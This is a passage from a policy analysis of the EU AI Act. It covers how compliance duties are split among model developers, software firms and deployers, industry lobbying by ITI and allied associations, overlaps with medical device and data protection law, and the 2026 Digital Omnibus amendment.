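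The Commission cannot add a ninth area to the high-risk list, although Parliament had wanted it to have that power. Motor insurance might fit under essential services, in which case the Commission could add it without a new law. Personalised prices in an online shop fit none of the eight areas, so adding them would take an amendment passed by Parliament and the Council.

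## Who should carry the duties, and how the Act fits with existing law

When a use is high-risk, some company has to test, document and monitor the system. Strayer gave ITI's clearest statement in its own name about who that should be, telling the US Senate subcommittee that responsibilities should follow each company's "role and function in the AI value chain". The value chain is made up of the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

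In Brussels, ITI made the request in joint texts, including an early one, ZPP's *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). ITI signed it on 4 October with ZPP, a Polish employers' union, and eight other organisations. The signatories also called the definition of AI "extremely broad", so ITI had joined that complaint sixteen months before the February 2023 statement.

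### The provider's share in 2021

The Commission borrowed its scheme from product safety law, under which the manufacturer is responsible for the product. The provider therefore had to carry out nearly all the high-risk duties, including monitoring the system after sale. Another company became the provider if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original company no longer counted as the provider.

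The ten signatories objected that this put "the main compliance burden on providers", even when a provider offered a general tool and had no high-risk use in mind. They gave the example of police starting to use an open service for detecting deepfakes. They argued that the provider in such a case often has neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the high-risk requirements, and that suppliers often cannot see what customers do with their services after the sale. DIGITALEUROPE had argued two months earlier that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system, or the data that customers will feed into it.

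The complaint had some basis. Under the 2021 text, a tool with no high-risk purpose was not high-risk, so its provider had few duties. But the rule on changed purposes covered only systems that were already high-risk, so it was unclear who became the provider when the police used a harmless tool for a high-risk purpose. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the think tank CEPS, criticised the proposal's "linear view of the AI value chain", in which one company sells the system and is responsible for it. They described seven arrangements that such a rule would have to handle.

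### A model developer, a software firm and an employer

Suppose a developer trains a large language model. A software firm fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer then uses the tool to fill vacancies.

| Task | Model developer | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Can check the original training data | Can check the hiring data it added | Can check the applications it enters |
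| Know the purpose | Knows only what the model can do in general | Chooses the purpose | Knows the particular job |
| Test for unfair results | Can test the model on general tasks | Can test the finished ranker before sale | Can compare rankings with real hiring outcomes |
| Oversee the use | Usually cannot see it | Sees complaints and any logs it receives | Can overrule a ranking or stop using the tool |

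The software firm was the provider under the 2021 text because it chose the purpose and sold the ranker. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* argues that fine-tuning probably counts as a significant alteration, which would also make the firm the provider. The model developer had almost no duties, because high-risk duties depended on an intended purpose and a general model has no particular one.

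That left the software firm to vouch for training data it had never seen. According to the article, it is close to impossible for such a firm to guarantee the quality of the original data, and similarly doubtful that it could provide the technical documentation. This seems slightly too strong for testing, because if the ranker unfairly ranks women lower, the firm can discover that from the rankings and adjust the tool or switch to another model. But it cannot trace the fault to the original data or document how another company collected them.

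### What the Council and Parliament proposed for general-purpose AI

National governments changed their minds about general-purpose AI within a year. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed clarifying that the Act covered such AI only if it had a high-risk purpose. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the French presidency then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might become part of a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency proposed all the high-risk duties. The Council's general approach of December 2022 left the Commission to work out how those duties would apply. It also exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith.

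Parliament chose to regulate foundation models (large models that other companies build on) whatever their eventual use. In a note from the trilogue, the Council of the EU describes both institutions' additions as attempts to distribute responsibilities "more fairly".

Industry associations opposed these changes in three joint statements. In the first, on 27 September 2022, ten associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and hurt open-source development (BSA, 2022). BSA's release does not name the ten associations, so it does not show whether ITI was one of them.

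The argument is strong against the Czech proposal, because a model developer cannot design human oversight for a hiring tool that another company has not yet thought of. It is weaker against a duty to document the model's training data, since the developer can do that without knowing what customers will build.

ITI signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* of 29 September 2023. By then the signatories accepted rules for general-purpose AI "if used for high-risk applications". They wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their own liability for what third parties do, and they wanted companies along the chain to share relevant information.

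Letting a developer forbid high-risk uses is reasonable if the developer enforces the ban. Limits on liability are harder to defend, because a large model developer can write them into its standard terms and a small software firm will have to accept them. The same problem affects the "contractual freedom" to allocate duties that ITI and its co-signatories requested in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of February 2023. Parliament's text would have restricted unfair contract terms that stronger companies imposed on small firms or start-ups.

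On 27 November 2023, with the trilogue almost over, ITI, CCIA and four other associations objected to plans to class some models as "highly capable" or "high impact". They argued that the criteria had no clear link to the risk of the systems people would build with the models. But they also asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities and limitations, to help with compliance in high-risk uses. A developer could hardly do this without documenting its model before it knew which customers planned high-risk uses. The request therefore supports attaching some duties to the model itself.

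Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations wanted much more. With 57 further signatories, they called for the EU to regulate general-purpose AI across its life cycle and not exempt the original developers, as Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports. ITI's own principle that a duty belongs with the company able to meet it supports their position on at least one duty, since it would make the company that trained the model responsible for checking the original training data.

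### How the final Act divides the duties

The software firm is still the provider of the ranker and has all the high-risk duties. It must also have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs from them. The parties can divide costs in the contract, but the firm remains responsible to the authorities for the ranker. The final Act leaves out Parliament's restriction on unfair terms, but the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

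The Act gives the employer more duties than the 2021 proposal did. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the ranker, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Strayer had told the senators that disclosure should be the deployer's responsibility, and that developers should not prohibit it in their terms of sale. The Act is close to ITI's view on this point, although providers still have a separate duty to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a chatbot. A private employer does not normally have to assess the ranker's effect on fundamental rights. That duty applies mainly to public bodies, companies providing public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems.

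Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. They must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* says these rules mostly concern transparency and intellectual property, and finds a significant number of "tensions and contradictions" in them.

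Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Lawmakers adopted the kind of tier that ITI had opposed in November 2023. The associations were right that computing power is a poor guide to whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. But the tier addresses dangers that a very capable model could pose across many uses at once, and the provider of one hiring tool could not manage those.

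Other requests were more successful. A company that turns a harmless system into a high-risk one now clearly becomes its provider, which resolves most of the uncertainty in the deepfake example. The original provider must help the new one comply, unless the original provider has clearly prohibited converting its system to high-risk use. The September 2023 signatories therefore largely got the right to forbid such uses, though a model developer that exercises this right must still provide the general documentation.

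In most cases, the software firm also avoids becoming a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it modifies the model heavily. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a firm fine-tuning on hiring records is very unlikely to reach.

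Information about failures moves less freely along the chain. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) points out that developers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after sale. These developers and the companies downstream also don't have to tell one another about serious incidents. If a fault in the model causes the ranker to reject qualified people, the software firm may have to report it to an authority, but other firms using the same model may not be told. Both ITI's coalition and its critics had reason to want this weakness fixed.

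### Products that already have their own law

ITI also repeatedly signed requests that the Act not duplicate other EU law. The October 2021 signatories wanted the Commission to build on data protection, product safety and other sectoral laws, because companies might otherwise face conflicting obligations. The laws listed in the September 2023 request included those on copyright, online platforms and political advertising. Strayer, on behalf of ITI alone, had set a similar condition for new American legislation, citing the Civil Rights Act as a law that already addresses bias.

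For physical products the overlap runs through the product-law list, which names the EU safety laws whose products can make an AI system high-risk. The list has two parts:

- Section A includes the laws on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products if the product needs an outside safety check.
- Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars, ships and railways. The high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under the sectoral law.

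The Commission's 2021 text already included this split. As reproduced in a Council of the EU working paper, the text applied only the article on reviewing the Act to AI in products such as tractors, motorcycles and ships' equipment.

A company that makes software to mark possible tumours on medical scans must comply with medical device law. It must show that the software is safe and works clinically, manage its risks, keep technical documentation and watch for problems after sale. For most diagnostic software, an independent inspection body checks this before the maker can sell it. Because medical devices are in Section A, the maker must also meet the AI Act's requirements. Some of these, such as risk management, documentation and monitoring, repeat the medical ones in different words, but the Act also adds requirements such as automatic logging and a check of the training data for bias.

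This is less wasteful than two separate procedures because the maker can combine its documents and the medical inspection body checks the AI requirements as part of its usual assessment. The maker still has to work out where the two sets of definitions differ, and the inspectors need to know about AI as well as medicine.

Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports industry's argument that the EU could adapt the existing frameworks for medical devices and industrial equipment instead of adding another layer of rules. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs about €3.3 billion a year. That figure covers the whole Act and does not separate out the cost of duplicated compliance work.

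### The case for one law across all sectors

Sectoral law usually covers the harms that lawmakers had in mind when they wrote it. Medical device law is mainly about health and safety. If the scan software works worse for an ethnic group that was rare in its training data, that law may cover this as poor clinical performance. It is less suited to a triage tool that is accurate overall but sends patients from poorer districts to the back of the queue. The AI Act covers discrimination and other fundamental rights in every sector, so protection does not depend on whether each older law mentions them.

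This argument is much stronger for medical devices than for lifts. A faulty lift door can injure someone, but it rarely determines who gets a service. For products like lifts, existing safety law with a few added AI requirements would probably protect people about as well.

The best evidence on overlap comes from a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, in which Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compared the Act with data, platform, cybersecurity and general product law. They conclude that many obligations are reasonable in isolation, but companies subject to several laws at once often face duplicate, inconsistent or unclear requirements. They think small European firms may suffer more than multinationals, which can absorb the cost more easily. On that view, ITI's largest members have less to lose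 than small firms do.

One overlap Graux and colleagues found affects banks that score loan applicants. Before using such a system, a bank must assess its impact on fundamental rights under the AI Act. It will usually also need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In both, the bank describes the system, who it affects and what could go wrong, but the assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority. The Act lets the bank build on its privacy assessment, which should remove some of the repetition. To reduce it further, Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities recognise each other's assessments and issue joint guidance.

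The study gives the coalition solid support on duplication, though it compares legal texts and does not measure what the overlaps cost. It also complicates the case for a single law by warning that the Act extends product safety methods to areas such as human rights, where conventional checks may not work well. An inspector can test how often software misses a tumour but has no comparable test for whether a tool respects human dignity. Still, that is a reason to improve the rights checks, not to leave the whole matter to sectoral laws that may have none.

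### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission's amendment of November 2025 gave industry a chance to reopen the question. On 10 April 2026, ITI and fourteen other associations published BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They fully supported Parliament's plan to move the laws in Section A of the product-law list to Section B, which they said would avoid "unnecessary duplication" and keep safety standards high. The European carmakers' association also signed, although cars were already in Section B.

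The move would have put the scan software under one main rulebook. The AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer have applied directly, and the Commission would have had to write suitable AI requirements into medical device law. Support went beyond industry, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also suggests a shift towards Section B. The risk is delay, since patients would have had only the existing protection of medical device law until the Commission wrote the new requirements. If it wrote them sector by sector, protection could also have varied between products.

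The Act's duties still seem to apply directly to at least some AI that is high-risk because of product safety law. The amendment sets a separate starting date for such AI, which would have little point if the duties no longer applied directly to any of it.

The signatories got the fixed deadlines they wanted. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to when technical standards and other support were ready, with a final cut-off date. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, which make planning easier for companies but give them no extra time if the standards are late.

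The new dates delay the duties for the applicant ranker and the bank's credit scoring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. They delay the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Medical device law already applies to the scan software, so its maker needs the medical safety checks now. No comparable product law covers the ranker, so until December 2027 applicants have to rely mainly on data protection, employment and anti-discrimination law.
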